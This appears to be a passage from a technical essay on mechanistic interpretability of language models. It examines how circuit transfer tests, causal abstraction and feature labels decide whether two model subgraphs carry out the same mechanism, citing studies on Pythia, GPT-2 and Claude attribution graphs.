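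The swap also doesn't show how general the later step is. California features might promote "Sacramento" whenever the model is about to name a city. Injecting them into a prompt about the largest city in the state containing Dallas would help to check this, because the correct answer for California is "Los Angeles". Putting the Texas features into the Oakland prompt would test whether the swap works in both directions.

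Whether two parts count as interchangeable also depends on how strongly the features are injected. The swaps place US states and other places in one category if any strength is allowed, but some of the other places might drop out if the injected features can be no stronger than they normally are. A claim that two parts are interchangeable should therefore include the injection strength the swap required.

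### Running one task's circuit on another

Swaps test one step at a time, but researchers can also test a whole circuit. They keep the circuit found for one task, disable the rest of the model, and check whether the circuit can do another task. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) argued for comparing circuits this way because overlap between circuits is a poor substitute for this test. Their paper also introduced EAP-IG, one of the scoring methods that Li and Subramani later used.

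They worked with GPT-2 Small, which has 32,491 edges between its attention heads, MLP blocks, input and output. In one task the model completes "Tirana, the capital of" with "Albania", and the corrupted version of the prompt names a different capital. While the model reads the normal prompt, every edge outside the circuit carries its value from the corrupted one. The input to a component $v$ is then

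$$\sum_{u \to v} \big[\, i_{uv}\, z_u + (1-i_{uv})\, z'_u \,\big]$$

where $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the edge from $u$ to $v$ belongs to the circuit and 0 if it doesn't, $z_u$ is the output of $u$ in the current run, and $z'_u$ is its output on the corrupted prompt.

A circuit is faithful if the model still behaves normally under this treatment. If the full model scores $b$ on normal prompts and $b'$ on corrupted ones, and the circuit scores $m$, then

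$$\mathrm{faithfulness} = \frac{m-b'}{b-b'}$$

Suppose the score is the model's preference for the right country over the wrong one, and it is 5 on normal prompts and −5 on corrupted ones. A circuit that scores 3.5 has a faithfulness of 0.85.

For each of nine tasks, Hanna and colleagues took the smallest circuit they had found with a faithfulness of at least 0.85 and ran it on the other tasks. On average, the overlap between two circuits was a good predictor of how well they worked on each other's tasks, with a correlation of 0.86 for shared components and 0.83 for shared edges. These correlations are high partly because circuits with almost nothing in common rarely work on each other's tasks, while identical circuits always do.

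In the middle range, overlap did not reliably predict whether one task's circuit would work on another task. The circuit for naming a capital's country had a Jaccard index of 0.58 with the circuit for naming a category, as in "diamonds, and other gems". The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit had only 0.2 on the category task. Two circuits for continuing with a larger number, one for prices and one for sequences, overlapped only slightly more, at 0.64, and each worked well on the other's task. Hanna and colleagues explain that it matters which edges two circuits share, since some, such as the edge from the input to the first MLP block, are often crucial.

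The capitals and categories example also shows that transfer can succeed in one direction and fail in the other. Sameness has to hold in both directions, so a transfer test for it must succeed both ways. The test also has to take size into account. The category circuit was much larger than the others and was moderately faithful on two further tasks, verb agreement and gender bias. The complete model can do every task, so a test that ignored size would count it as the same motif as every circuit inside it.

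### Many circuits for one copying task

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses transfer to study a case where the task never changes. Each prompt consists of five words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and then the first five words again. The model should continue with the target. This requires only copying, so the meaning of the words is irrelevant.

Bayat Makou and colleagues varied how common the prompts' words were in the models' training data. They drew each prompt's words from one of four frequency bands, with 703 lowercase words of matched length in each. A fifth, control condition sampled from all four bands in proportion to frequency. They found circuits with ACDC, an algorithm that tries removing each edge in turn and discards it if the model's output changes by less than a threshold. They ran ACDC on three sets of prompts for each condition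 in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, producing 75 circuits.

The circuits looked specialised when compared by their edges. In every model, two circuits from the same band overlapped more, on average, than two from different bands. The difference in Jaccard index was small, between 0.013 and 0.032, but its confidence interval excluded zero each time. In the largest model, the average was 0.385 within bands and 0.366 between bands. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words also tended to have more edges. An analyst who compared only edges might conclude that the models copy rare and common words by different mechanisms.

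To test this, Bayat Makou and colleagues started from a core of edges found in all five conditions. They added the edges specific to one band $b$ and measured how much accuracy rose on that band, $\Delta_b$, and on each other condition $b'$, $\Delta_{b \to b'}$. Transfer efficiency is the average rise on the other four conditions divided by the rise on the band itself:

$$TE(b)=\frac{\tfrac{1}{4}\sum_{b'\neq b}\Delta_{b\to b'}}{\Delta_b}$$

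A value of 1 means the added edges help every condition equally, and a value near 0 means they help only their own condition. In the largest model, the added edges raised accuracy by 75.6 points on their own band and 73.3 points on the others, an efficiency of 97%. Efficiency was lowest, at 81%, in the smallest model, which often failed the task even with all its edges. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by at most 3 points.

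The paper defines band-specific edges as those found in only one condition, but this test almost certainly added every edge outside the core, including many that several conditions share. In all five models, the rise in accuracy on a band's own prompts equals the accuracy of the full circuit minus that of the core, to within 0.1 points. The paper also reports that edges found in only one condition contribute almost nothing. If the test did add every edge outside the core, the 81% to 97% is good evidence that whole circuits transfer between bands, but it is little evidence about the edges unique to one band.

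The core alone recovered 14% of the full circuit's accuracy in the largest model and 71% in the smallest. Adding edges found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of that gap in every model above 70 million parameters. Edges found in only one condition gave about zero accuracy on their own. The heads that do the copying, by finding the earlier occurrence of the repeated words and attending to what came next, were concentrated in the core. In the largest model, the core contained all 25 heads with this attention pattern.

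Bayat Makou and colleagues call the mismatch "phantom specialization". The circuits differ in structure as if each were adapted to its band, but tests of their function show no reliable sign of adaptation.

In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three circuits extracted from the same band, yet those circuits worked equally well on each other's prompts. Redundancy is a plausible explanation. Suppose a model can send the same information along two routes, either of which is enough. If ACDC tests the first route before the second, removing it changes little, so the algorithm discards it. The second route is then essential and stays. A small difference between prompts can make the first route seem slightly more important, so that ACDC keeps it and discards the second.

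EAP-IG selected quite different edges from ACDC, and its circuits also showed no consistent advantage for a circuit's own band. This is limited support because, at the same size as the ACDC circuits, EAP-IG circuits recovered at most 15% of the complete model's accuracy in the four larger models. They had to be up to five times as large to recover half.

The other check used interchange interventions. Bayat Makou and colleagues copied the residual stream at the final position from a prompt in one band into a run on a prompt from another. In the four larger models, the answer switched to the inserted prompt's target at least 94% of the time. Success rates for swaps between bands and swaps within a band differed by at most 0.4 points.

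However, these swaps were made at the layer where they worked best, which was the last layer in three of the five models. The prediction depends only on that layer's output, so replacing that output with the other prompt's must produce the other prompt's answer, however the model computed it. In the other two models, only two layers came after the swap. The high accuracy therefore shows mainly that the bands share a format for a nearly finished answer. The California swap is more informative about mechanism because it replaced a middle step, and the model still had to compute the capital.

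### Keep only the selected edges

Transfer tests can also go wrong if they keep more of the model than the circuit contains. Suppose an attention head has edges to 40 later components, and the circuit includes three of those edges. Edge-level evaluation keeps the three and corrupts the other 37. Source-level evaluation keeps all 40 because at least one of the head's outgoing edges is in the circuit. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, most circuit studies evaluate at the level of whole components or sources.

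This can make a poor circuit look excellent. In the largest Pythia model, the core's accuracy was about 12% when only its own edges were kept and about 97% when all outgoing edges from the same components were kept. The inflation was 85 percentage points in this model and 22 in the smallest. In the extreme case, a circuit with a single edge from every component would perform exactly like the complete model.

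Source-level evaluation is especially unsuitable for deciding whether two circuits are the same, because it keeps the same connections for any two circuits with the same source components, even if their edges are entirely different. Two such circuits will therefore transfer to each other perfectly.

### Can the test find a real difference?

A test that finds no difference is convincing only if it would have detected a difference that existed. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task in which the correct answer depended on a cue at the start of the prompt. With one cue, the model had to copy a word from the prompt. With the other, it had to ignore the rest of the prompt and use a table memorised in training. Seven of the ten models learned both rules.

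Before looking for circuits, the researchers checked that the rules used separate components. In six of the seven models, removing the attention heads after the first layer impaired copying but preserved the memorised answers. Removing the MLP blocks in those layers did the opposite.

They then ran the same circuit analysis on these six models:

| Comparison | Jaccard index | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
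| Same rule, different sets of prompts | 0.79 | Accuracy ratio of 0.999 |
| Different rules | 0.21 | Transfer efficiency of −0.06 |

The components specific to one rule did not help with the other, so the method can detect two clearly separate mechanisms. But the researchers had designed the task to produce this difference, and measuring overlap alone would have revealed it. The experiment does not show that transfer can distinguish mechanisms that partly overlap, or that compete within a large pretrained model.

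Bayat Makou and colleagues also repeated the main analysis on verb agreement, with another 75 circuits. Each model had to choose "is" or "are" to match a subject when a nearer noun had the opposite number. Across the three bands with matched word lengths, transfer efficiency was 94% to 99%. Edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. One model, Pythia-410M, showed a statistically reliable advantage for a circuit's own band, but of only 1.9 points.

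Some of the copying results did not recur in the replication. Circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger, and circuits from different frequency bands overlapped about as much as circuits from the same band. The replication supports the claim that circuits with different edges can be interchangeable, but gives less reason to think that word frequency affects circuit structure in general. The experiments on both tasks used a single family of fairly small models.

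### What can change the verdict

The type of ablation affects how well circuits seem to transfer. On the copying task, Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the transfer test with all three types:

| Model | Resample ablation | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 81% | 87% | Undefined |
| Pythia-160M | 93% | 96% | 100% |
| Pythia-410M | 96% | 81% | Undefined |
| Pythia-1B | 94% | 84% | Undefined |
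| Pythia-1.4B | 97% | 66% | Undefined |

With a 90% threshold for a match, the largest model's circuits would count as the same under resample ablation but not under mean ablation. Values are undefined where adding edges lowered accuracy on the circuit's own band or raised it by less than one point, because the ratio would not be meaningful.

Resample ablation showed a small but statistically significant advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points for a circuit's own band. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this advantage to the ablation method because it disappeared under zero ablation. That argument is not very convincing for the three largest models, since zero ablation left them almost unable to do the task, with little room for any advantage to appear. Under mean ablation, the advantage in those models was larger, at about 5 to 7 points, but not statistically significant. The evidence fits a single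 mechanism, but a small amount of real specialisation remains possible.

Backup pathways also complicate the evidence. When researchers remove an important attention head, other heads sometimes compensate by contributing more. McGrath and colleagues (2023, cited by Bayat Makou and colleagues) called this the Hydra effect. Removing a part may therefore have little effect even if the model normally relies on it.

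Backups can also make one mechanism look like two. Suppose the shortcut from Dallas to "say Austin" is strong enough to produce the answer alone, but the one from Oakland to "say Sacramento" is too weak. The model would still answer "Austin" with the Texas features suppressed, but would no longer answer "Sacramento" with the California features suppressed. The interventions would have different effects even if the model normally used the same two steps for both prompts. Holding attention patterns fixed, as Lindsey and colleagues did, hides some of this compensation because no head can change where it attends.

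Whether two circuits count as the same also depends on what is measured. Bayat Makou and colleagues judged circuits mostly by whether the most likely next word was correct. When they instead measured the layer at which the model's prediction settles, they found that it settled 78% to 90% of the way through the layers for rare words and 61% to 72% for common ones. The circuits can therefore count as the same for predicting accuracy but not for predicting where the prediction settles.

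The choice is harder for the bomb prompt, where the recorded output is "I", because many helpful replies also begin with "I". An intervention could stop the refusal without changing the first word, so an experiment would need to examine more of the reply.

How the analyst pairs the parts of two subgraphs can also affect whether they count as the same motif. Pairing was easy for the copying circuits, because the model and the layout of the prompts stayed the same and each edge corresponded to itself. For the Dallas and Oakland graphs, Lindsey and colleagues had to pair Texas with California based on their descriptions of the features. If a swap fails, the subgraphs may be different motifs or the analyst may have paired the wrong parts.

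Two groups of features can seem to have the same job within a single calculation, yet suppressing each one can give results that don't fit the same pattern. Ameisen and colleagues studied how Haiku adds 36 and 59. When they suppressed the features for a final digit of 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to itself in the last place. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a final digit of 9 should give 92, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues advise against reading much into such patterns.

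### A transfer test for features and prompt families

The circuits in these transfer studies consist of attention heads and MLP blocks, while attribution graphs consist of features. Bayat Makou and colleagues leave open whether phantom specialization also occurs among features. Two circuits made of heads and MLP blocks can transfer perfectly even if the components they share carry different information. Bayat Makou and colleagues also treat an edge as present at every position in the prompt or at none, so a difference in where two bands use the same edge could go unnoticed.

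Researchers can run a feature-level test with the public library *circuit-tracer*, which lets them set features to any value and observe the output. Anthropic has used open-source circuit-tracing software to study multi-step reasoning in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B.

A good first test would use the two prompt families that Franco and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small, which differ in the order of the names. A researcher could keep only the edges selected in the circuit for one order, run the model on prompts with the other order, and then do the reverse. Random circuits of the same size would provide a lower baseline, and a second circuit extracted from the same family would show how much accuracy to expect from a true match.

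If each family's circuit worked almost as well on the other family's prompts, the two circuits would probably be alternative extracts from one mechanism. If each worked only on its own family's prompts, they would be better candidates for separate motifs. If only one circuit worked on both families, that would suggest it contains the parts required for the other family's prompts, perhaps only because it is larger.

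The test would have to distinguish between the signals a head receives, because head (9,9) relies on different signals in the two families. A test that kept whole connections between heads might let either signal through and show a match. The attention patterns would also have to be free to change. Freezing them, as in an attribution graph, would fix where each head attends regardless of the signals it receives.

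A similar experiment could help explain why Li and Subramani found little reuse of neurons across addition problems. Researchers could keep only the neurons selected for one problem and test whether the model can still solve others. If it can, the low overlap would mostly be an artifact of how the neurons were selected. If it can't, that would be better evidence that the model uses partly different machinery for each problem.

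### What interventions imply for the two pairs of prompts

For the Dallas and Oakland prompts, evidence of a shared motif depends on whether the experiment swaps corresponding parts or reuses the same ones. Swapping Texas features for California features works, at least in the direction Lindsey and colleagues report. Keeping only the Dallas features and running them on the Oakland prompt would probably fail, because it would remove the California features needed for that prompt. A feature transfer test would therefore reject a plausible match unless it treated the two states' features as interchangeable.

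Nobody appears to have published a swap between the Dallas and bomb prompts. An analyst who matched features by their wiring might pair Texas with "making a bomb" and put the bomb features into the Dallas prompt. It is unclear what answer this should produce, since making a bomb has no capital. If the two subgraphs were the same motif, the later part of the Dallas circuit should be able to use the new input, but there is no reason to expect that it could.

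| Test | Dallas and Oakland | Dallas and bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the middle step changes the answer | Match expected | Match expected |
| Swapping the middle step gives the predicted answer | Match, shown in one direction | No match expected |
| One prompt's features, unchanged, work on the other | No match expected | No match expected |

Removal is too permissive a test, because almost any two subgraphs with an important middle step would pass it. Swapping gives the expected result on both pairs, but someone must first decide that Texas corresponds to California because each is the state containing the city in its prompt.

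## Formal results on when two circuits carry out the same algorithm

Lindsey and colleagues paired the Texas features with the California features because both seemed to have the same role, representing the state that contains the city. Under the functional-role criterion, sameness depends on roles like this one. Applying the criterion strictly requires a way to tell when part of a network actually carries out a given step of an algorithm.

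### Causal abstraction

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, offer a mathematical answer. They compare two causal models, each a set of variables with a rule for computing every variable from others. The low-level model is the network. The high-level model is an algorithm that a person can follow, such as this one for the Dallas prompt:

$$S = \mathrm{state}(\text{city}), \qquad C = \mathrm{capital}(S)$$

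An alignment connects the algorithm to the network. It assigns each variable a set of network parts that doesn't overlap with any other variable's set, and leaves any remaining parts unassigned. It also provides a map from the activations of those parts to the values of the variable. In this example, the parts for $S$ could be all the features for US states, and the map would give $S$ = Texas when the Texas features are strongly active.

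The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention $i$ that the alignment can translate,

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the network after the intervention, $\tau$ translates activations into values of the algorithm's variables, and $\omega$ translates the intervention into a change to the algorithm $\mathcal{H}$. Changing the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the change and then running the algorithm. Setting $S$ to California in the algorithm gives "Sacramento", and putting the California features into the Dallas prompt gave the same answer, which confirmed one instance of the equation.

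A full test would cover many states and cities. The attribution graph for one prompt can help researchers choose which features to assign to $S$, but the equation describes what the model does when $S$ takes other values. Exact matches are rare in practice, so researchers usually report interchange accuracy, which Geiger and colleagues treat as a measure of approximate abstraction.

This approach treats Texas and California as two values of one variable, so the Dallas and Oakland subgraphs can match even though neither would work with only the other's features.

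Several neurons can also represent one variable jointly. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a small network that receives two pairs of objects and decides whether both pairs match or both differ. Two of its neurons compute $\max(0, x_1-x_2)$ and $\max(0, x_2-x_1)$. One of them is zero even when the first two objects differ, but both are zero only when the objects match, so the variable "the first pair matches" needs both neurons. In a network trained on this task, earlier work could not match the algorithm's variables to sets of neurons. It found a match only after rotating the activation space, with each variable corresponding to a set of directions spread over many neurons.

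### From one network to two subgraphs

Causal abstraction suggests the following definition. Let $A$ be an algorithm and $\mathcal{C}$ a class of permitted mappings. Two subgraphs $G_1$ and $G_2$ carry out the same algorithm, relative to $A$ and $\mathcal{C}$, if $A$ is an abstraction of $G_1$ under one mapping in $\mathcal{C}$ and of $G_2$ under another.

The definition is nearly trivial if any shared algorithm counts. "Read the prompt and give the answer" is a one-step algorithm, and it fits every circuit that answers correctly. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proves that two models with the same outputs always have a common interpretation if the level of detail is left open. It also describes a network that runs two circuits side by side and averages their outputs. Both circuits are abstractions of this network, however different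 they are.

Leaving $A$ open also causes the transitivity problem that arose for overlap thresholds. A subgraph that fits two algorithms may share one with a second subgraph and the other with a third, even though the second and third subgraphs have no algorithm in common at that level of detail.

### When the mapping does the work

Specifying the algorithm isn't enough to show that two circuits both carry it out if the mappings between circuit and algorithm are unrestricted. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, with unrestricted mappings and under fairly weak assumptions, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves the task.

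Two of their assumptions show how this can happen. The first is that different inputs produce different activations at every layer. The activations therefore identify the whole input, and a complicated enough mapping can compute from them the value the algorithm's variable should have. The second is that, for each possible output, every layer has a setting of its activations that produces it. When an experimenter changes the variable, the mapping can translate the change into activations that produce the output the algorithm predicts. The mapping can therefore, in effect, carry out the algorithm even if the network does not.

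Sutter and colleagues showed that this also happens in practice. They used the indirect object identification task, with an algorithm that has a single intermediate variable for the order of the two names. Their most flexible mappings, which were neural networks, reached 100% interchange accuracy on Pythia models with random weights. These mappings also aligned the algorithm with the two smallest trained models, which can't do the task. A model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task at around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer mapping was nearly perfect at every step, including before training. Linear mappings came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model.

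However, the learned mappings had low accuracy on prompts with names that were not in their training data. The proof guarantees that a perfect mapping exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that a learned one will work on new inputs. Testing on new names therefore helps catch mappings that have only memorised their training examples. Restricting mappings to linear ones also helps, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify their intuition that the linear results are more trustworthy.

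Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised this difficulty in older philosophical debates about computation. They argued that if any mapping from physical states to computational states is allowed, almost any object can count as running almost any program. Geiger, Harding and Icard respond by defining implementation relative to a class of permitted translations. They argue that the choice of which translations to permit is best explored in connection with generalisation and prediction.

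Attribution graphs restrict the mappings considerably, because analysts can only group features that the transcoder has learned. But analysts usually choose the groups after looking at the graph, which gives them some freedom to make an algorithm fit.

### Counting explanations in small networks

Even a little freedom can allow a very large number of explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR ("exclusive or").

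They first ran every possible circuit in the network as a standalone network and found that 85 reproduced XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, working forward from the inputs, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

One neuron can have several interpretations, depending on how high its activation must be to count as "true". Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are false, 0.5 when only the second is true, 0.6 when only the first is true, and 1.1 when both are true. With a cutoff of 0.3 the neuron computes OR, with 0.55 it copies the first input, and with 0.8 it computes AND. The choice of cutoff then affects which gates are possible in the next layer.

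Méloux and colleagues also started from algorithms and used interchange interventions to search for places in the network that matched them. They tested two algorithms for XOR and found 159 perfect mappings, with at least one for each algorithm, counting only minimal mappings to avoid near-duplicates. The stricter causal test therefore didn't narrow the candidates to one algorithm either.

They repeated both searches on many networks trained to compute simple logic gates. The table gives the median number of explanations per network, leaving out networks where a search found none:

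| Neurons in each hidden layer | Circuit interpretations | Perfect minimal mappings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect minimal mapping. The circuit counts are underestimates because Méloux and colleagues skipped the densest circuits to keep the search manageable.

Language models are very different from these networks, and they may have fewer alternative explanations relative to their size. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity, and a language model has to do many tasks with the same weights. However, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

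Méloux and colleagues suggest that having many explanations of a network may not matter if each one helps people predict and control it. This is reasonable for a single circuit, but it doesn't help with claims that two circuits share an algorithm. They list 56 formulas of limited depth that compute XOR. If two circuits each fit ten of these formulas, chosen at random, they would have at least one in common about 89% of the time. Finding an algorithm that fits both circuits is therefore weak evidence that they work the same way, unless the researchers chose the algorithm in advance or showed that few others fit.

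### Comparing families of implementations

Sun and Toneva accept that one circuit can have many interpretations and one interpretation many circuits. They therefore compare whole sets of circuits. An implementation of an interpretation $A$ is any circuit that $A$ describes, to within a permitted error, under a permitted alignment. Two interpretations are approximately equivalent if and only if their sets of implementations are approximately equivalent:

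$$d_{\mathrm{interp}}(A_1,A_2) = d_H\big(\Pi_1^{-1}(A_1),\ \Pi_2^{-1}(A_2)\big) < \varepsilon$$

Here $\Pi^{-1}(A)$ is the set of implementations of $A$ under the permitted alignments $\Pi$, and $d_H$ is the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance from any member of either set to the nearest member of the other. For example, the Hausdorff distance between {0, 1} and {0, 3} is 2, because 3 is 2 away from 1, the nearest member of the other set.

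Interpretive compression is the greatest distance between any two implementations of the same interpretation. It measures how much detail the interpretation leaves out. The interpretation "read the prompt and give the answer" has very high compression, since circuits that work in completely different ways all implement it. A description of every weight has zero compression, since it fits only one circuit.

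Compression matters because researchers can't list every implementation, and have to compare the models' internal activity instead. Let $d_{\mathrm{repr}}$ be the error left when a linear map predicts one model's activity from the other's, in both directions. Sun and Toneva prove that

$$d_{\mathrm{interp}}(A_1,A_2) \le \kappa(A_1)+\kappa(A_2)+d_{\mathrm{repr}}+\text{error terms}$$

where $\kappa$ is compression. Similar activity is therefore good evidence for equivalent interpretations only when compression is low. They also prove a bound in the other direction: if the activity differs by much more than the error terms, the interpretations can't be very close.

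Their algorithm, Congruity, applies this idea without first interpreting either model. It makes variants of each model by changing parts that don't matter for the task, which should leave the interpretation intact. It then checks whether each model's activity is closer to that of its own variant or to that of the other model. If $s$ counts how often the model's own variant is closer (ties included), over $n$ rounds with two comparisons each, the score is

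$$1-\left|\frac{s}{n}-1\right|$$

When the two models are indistinguishable, each comparison is equally likely to go either way, so $s/n$ and the score are both about 1. When each model is always closer to its own variant, $s/n$ is 2 and the score is 0.

The formula can give a perfect score of 1 to two families of variants that are easy to tell apart. This happens when the first model's variants are all very similar, while the second model's variants differ so much that the second model is always closer to the first model than to its own variant. One comparison then always succeeds and the other always fails, which produces the score of 1. Reporting the two comparisons separately would reveal the difference between the families.

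Sun and Toneva first tested Congruity on a problem with known answers. They wrote six procedures for checking whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 transformers for each. Scores were high for models with the same procedure and low for models with different ones. The average score was 0.43 among the four sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting procedures, so the score also reflected broader similarities.

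The next experiment compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on indirect object identification, where earlier studies had found different circuits in the two families. Average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. This is weaker evidence, because models in the same family also share training data and much of their design, and the experiment can't show whether the score detected a shared algorithm or only those other similarities.

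The last experiment comes closest to comparing prompts within one model. Sun and Toneva compared how GPT-2 identifies parts of speech with how it predicts ordinary text. The average score was 0.48 across all predicted tokens. It was significantly higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, which they had expected to depend more on syntax. Scores for articles and prepositions were close to the average.

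The method can therefore compare two tasks in one model, but not two single prompts. With one prompt on each side, a linear map can turn any nonzero list of activations into any other, so the Dallas prompt would seem identical to both the Oakland prompt and the bomb prompt. A usable test would need a large family of prompts on each side, such as questions about Texan cities and questions about Californian ones, and a way to pair them. State capitals and refusals have no obvious pairing, and the theorems give little help because they assume that the two circuits perform the same task with similar outputs.

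### Multiple realisation

Philosophers have long discussed whether categories defined by function can support predictions when their members differ physically. Putnam argued that some mental kinds can be realised by distinct physical kinds, and so can't be identical to any one of them (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Multiple Realizability*). Pain is the usual example, since an octopus may feel pain with a nervous system very unlike a human one.

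Jerry Fodor extended the argument in 1974 to sciences such as economics. People can pay with shells, banknotes or cheques. Economists can make useful generalisations about payments, but physicists have none about that assortment of objects. A functional kind can therefore include things of different physical kinds. On this view, "finding the state that contains the city" could be a good category even if the model used different parts for every state.

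Jaegwon Kim replied in 1992 that such categories are not projectible. His example was jade, a name that covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If every sample tested so far is jadeite, the results give little reason to expect the same of nephrite. Kim concluded that multiply realised psychological kinds would be "disqualified as proper scientific kinds". Ron McClamrock quotes this conclusion in *Emergence Unscathed* and rejects it.

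The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* surveys other replies to Putnam and Fodor. One is to treat human pain and octopus pain as separate kinds with separate explanations. Applied to motifs, this splits them too finely, state by state, just as a strict rule about independent failure does. Another reply is to identify the kind with a list of alternatives, such as "jadeite or nephrite". Critics object that such lists don't belong in scientific laws.

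Ned Block defended a middle position in 1997. He argued that there may be only a few practical ways to perform some functions, so things designed or selected for the same function can share other properties. But they needn't share every property, so researchers have to test Kim's objection one property at a time. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science likewise treats it as an empirical question whether something is multiply realised, and multiple realisation is probably true of memory but not of water.

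### One rhythm from many settings

A small circuit of nerve cells in the stomachs of lobsters and crabs is a good test case. It produces the pyloric rhythm, in which groups of cells fire in a fixed order. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a model with three cells and seven synapses, varying the properties of the cells and the strengths of the synapses. About 450,000, or 2%, produced a rhythm within the range measured in real lobsters. Some of these versions had almost identical activity despite very different settings.

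*When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* reports a similar result from other simulations. In one set, all the circuits fired in the same order with similar timing, but seven of their 15 parameters covered more than 94% of the permitted range. The rhythm therefore does little to constrain the value of any one of those seven.

Some other properties do generalise. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* reports that changes to the connections between cells disrupt the rhythm less than changes to the cells' own electrical properties. A biologist can use a finding like this without knowing each circuit's exact settings.

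Temperature is a harder case. In living crabs, the cells keep the same order and relative timing across a 15°C range, although the rhythm becomes two to three times as fast with warming. *Temperature compensation in a small rhythmic circuit* studied 36 models that had different settings but the same target rhythm at 10°C. Each model then needed a separate search for temperature sensitivities that would preserve the rhythm as the model warmed. Two circuits can therefore match at 10°C but not at 25°C, just as two subgraphs can match on every tested prompt and differ on the next one.

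Prinz, Bucher and Marder's simulations are sometimes a better analogy for one algorithm with different settings than for different algorithms. All 20 million versions had the same three cells and the same possible connections. An analyst who describes each version as cells that inhibit one another in turn will probably say the successful versions share a mechanism, while one who specifies the strength of each current will say they don't.

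### Choosing the algorithm and the mapping

A formal definition of the functional-role criterion makes claims of sameness refutable, because researchers have to state the algorithm, the permitted mappings, the interventions, the range of prompts and the accuracy they require. Others can then run the same test and may find that the claim fails.

It doesn't supply the algorithm, and Méloux and colleagues note that no systematic method exists for choosing which candidates to test. The choice of algorithm determines whether the subgraphs match for each pair of prompts, just as the description of the middle step does. Under "find the state, then its capital", the Dallas and Oakland subgraphs plausibly match and the bomb subgraph doesn't, because none of its groups represents a state. All three would count as different under a narrower algorithm and as the same under a broad enough one.

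The choice of mapping matters just as much. Mapping "making a bomb" to Texas and "I" to Austin would make the bomb subgraph fit the state-and-capital algorithm on that one prompt. Testing more prompts might show that the mapping doesn't generalise, but most analysts would reject it immediately because features about bombs don't represent Texas. That judgment depends on the labels people or language models have given the features.

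## Evidence from labels: how people and language models assign functional roles

To label a group of features "say a capital" is to claim that the group has a particular function. In an influential 1975 account of such claims, the philosopher Robert Cummins argued that a part has a function only relative to some capacity of the whole system that an analyst wants to explain, and that its function is what it contributes to that capacity. The heart's function is to pump if you want to explain how blood circulates, and to make sounds if you want to explain how doctors can detect a heart condition with a stethoscope.

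### The analyst chooses the capacity

Suppose an analyst wants to explain two-step recall, the capacity to identify something from a description and then retrieve a fact about it. Relative to that capacity, the Texas group in the Dallas graph and the California group in the Oakland graph have the same function, which is to identify the state. The "making a bomb" group has no function, because refusing a request is not two-step recall. The choice of capacity settles both comparisons before the analyst examines any features. If the analyst instead wanted to explain how the model picks the first word of its reply, they could assign the Texas and "making a bomb" groups the same function of passing information from a word in the prompt to the features that promote the output.

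Cummins thought such an analysis explains more when the parts' jobs are much simpler than the capacity and different in kind from it, and when only a complicated arrangement of the parts could produce the capacity. "Picks the first word" does poorly by this standard because the parts are arranged in a short chain. But the standard usually leaves several capacities worth analyzing, and the choice among them depends on the analyst's interests, as Craver argued about mechanisms.

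### How an analyst's categories enter a graph

People can introduce their own categories into a published graph when they choose which features to group, name the groups, drop the remaining features, and compare the names with those in other graphs.

Choosing which features belong in a group already requires judgment. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* describes a feature of Gemma 2 2B that is active on the Dallas prompt but fires on "capital" in passages about loans and markets. If an analyst puts this feature in the "capital" group, the group covers more than its name suggests. Leaving it out hides that the financial sense was also active.

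A label can hide ambiguity about a feature's role. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, label one feature "Say (capital)". It fires most strongly on "the" just before "capital city", which would fit a feature that promotes the word "capital". It also fires on "is" in "The capital city of Texas is Austin", which would fit a feature that promotes the names of capitals. Only the second role would help produce "Austin" on the Dallas prompt.

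The features that analysts drop can carry much of the influence from the prompt to the output. The Dallas graph in the same study has 1,182 features. A public human annotation on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring such graphs, keeps 21 of them in five groups, and these carry only about 30% of that influence. Birardi and Paulo's automatic method keeps 458 features in eight groups, which carry 53%.

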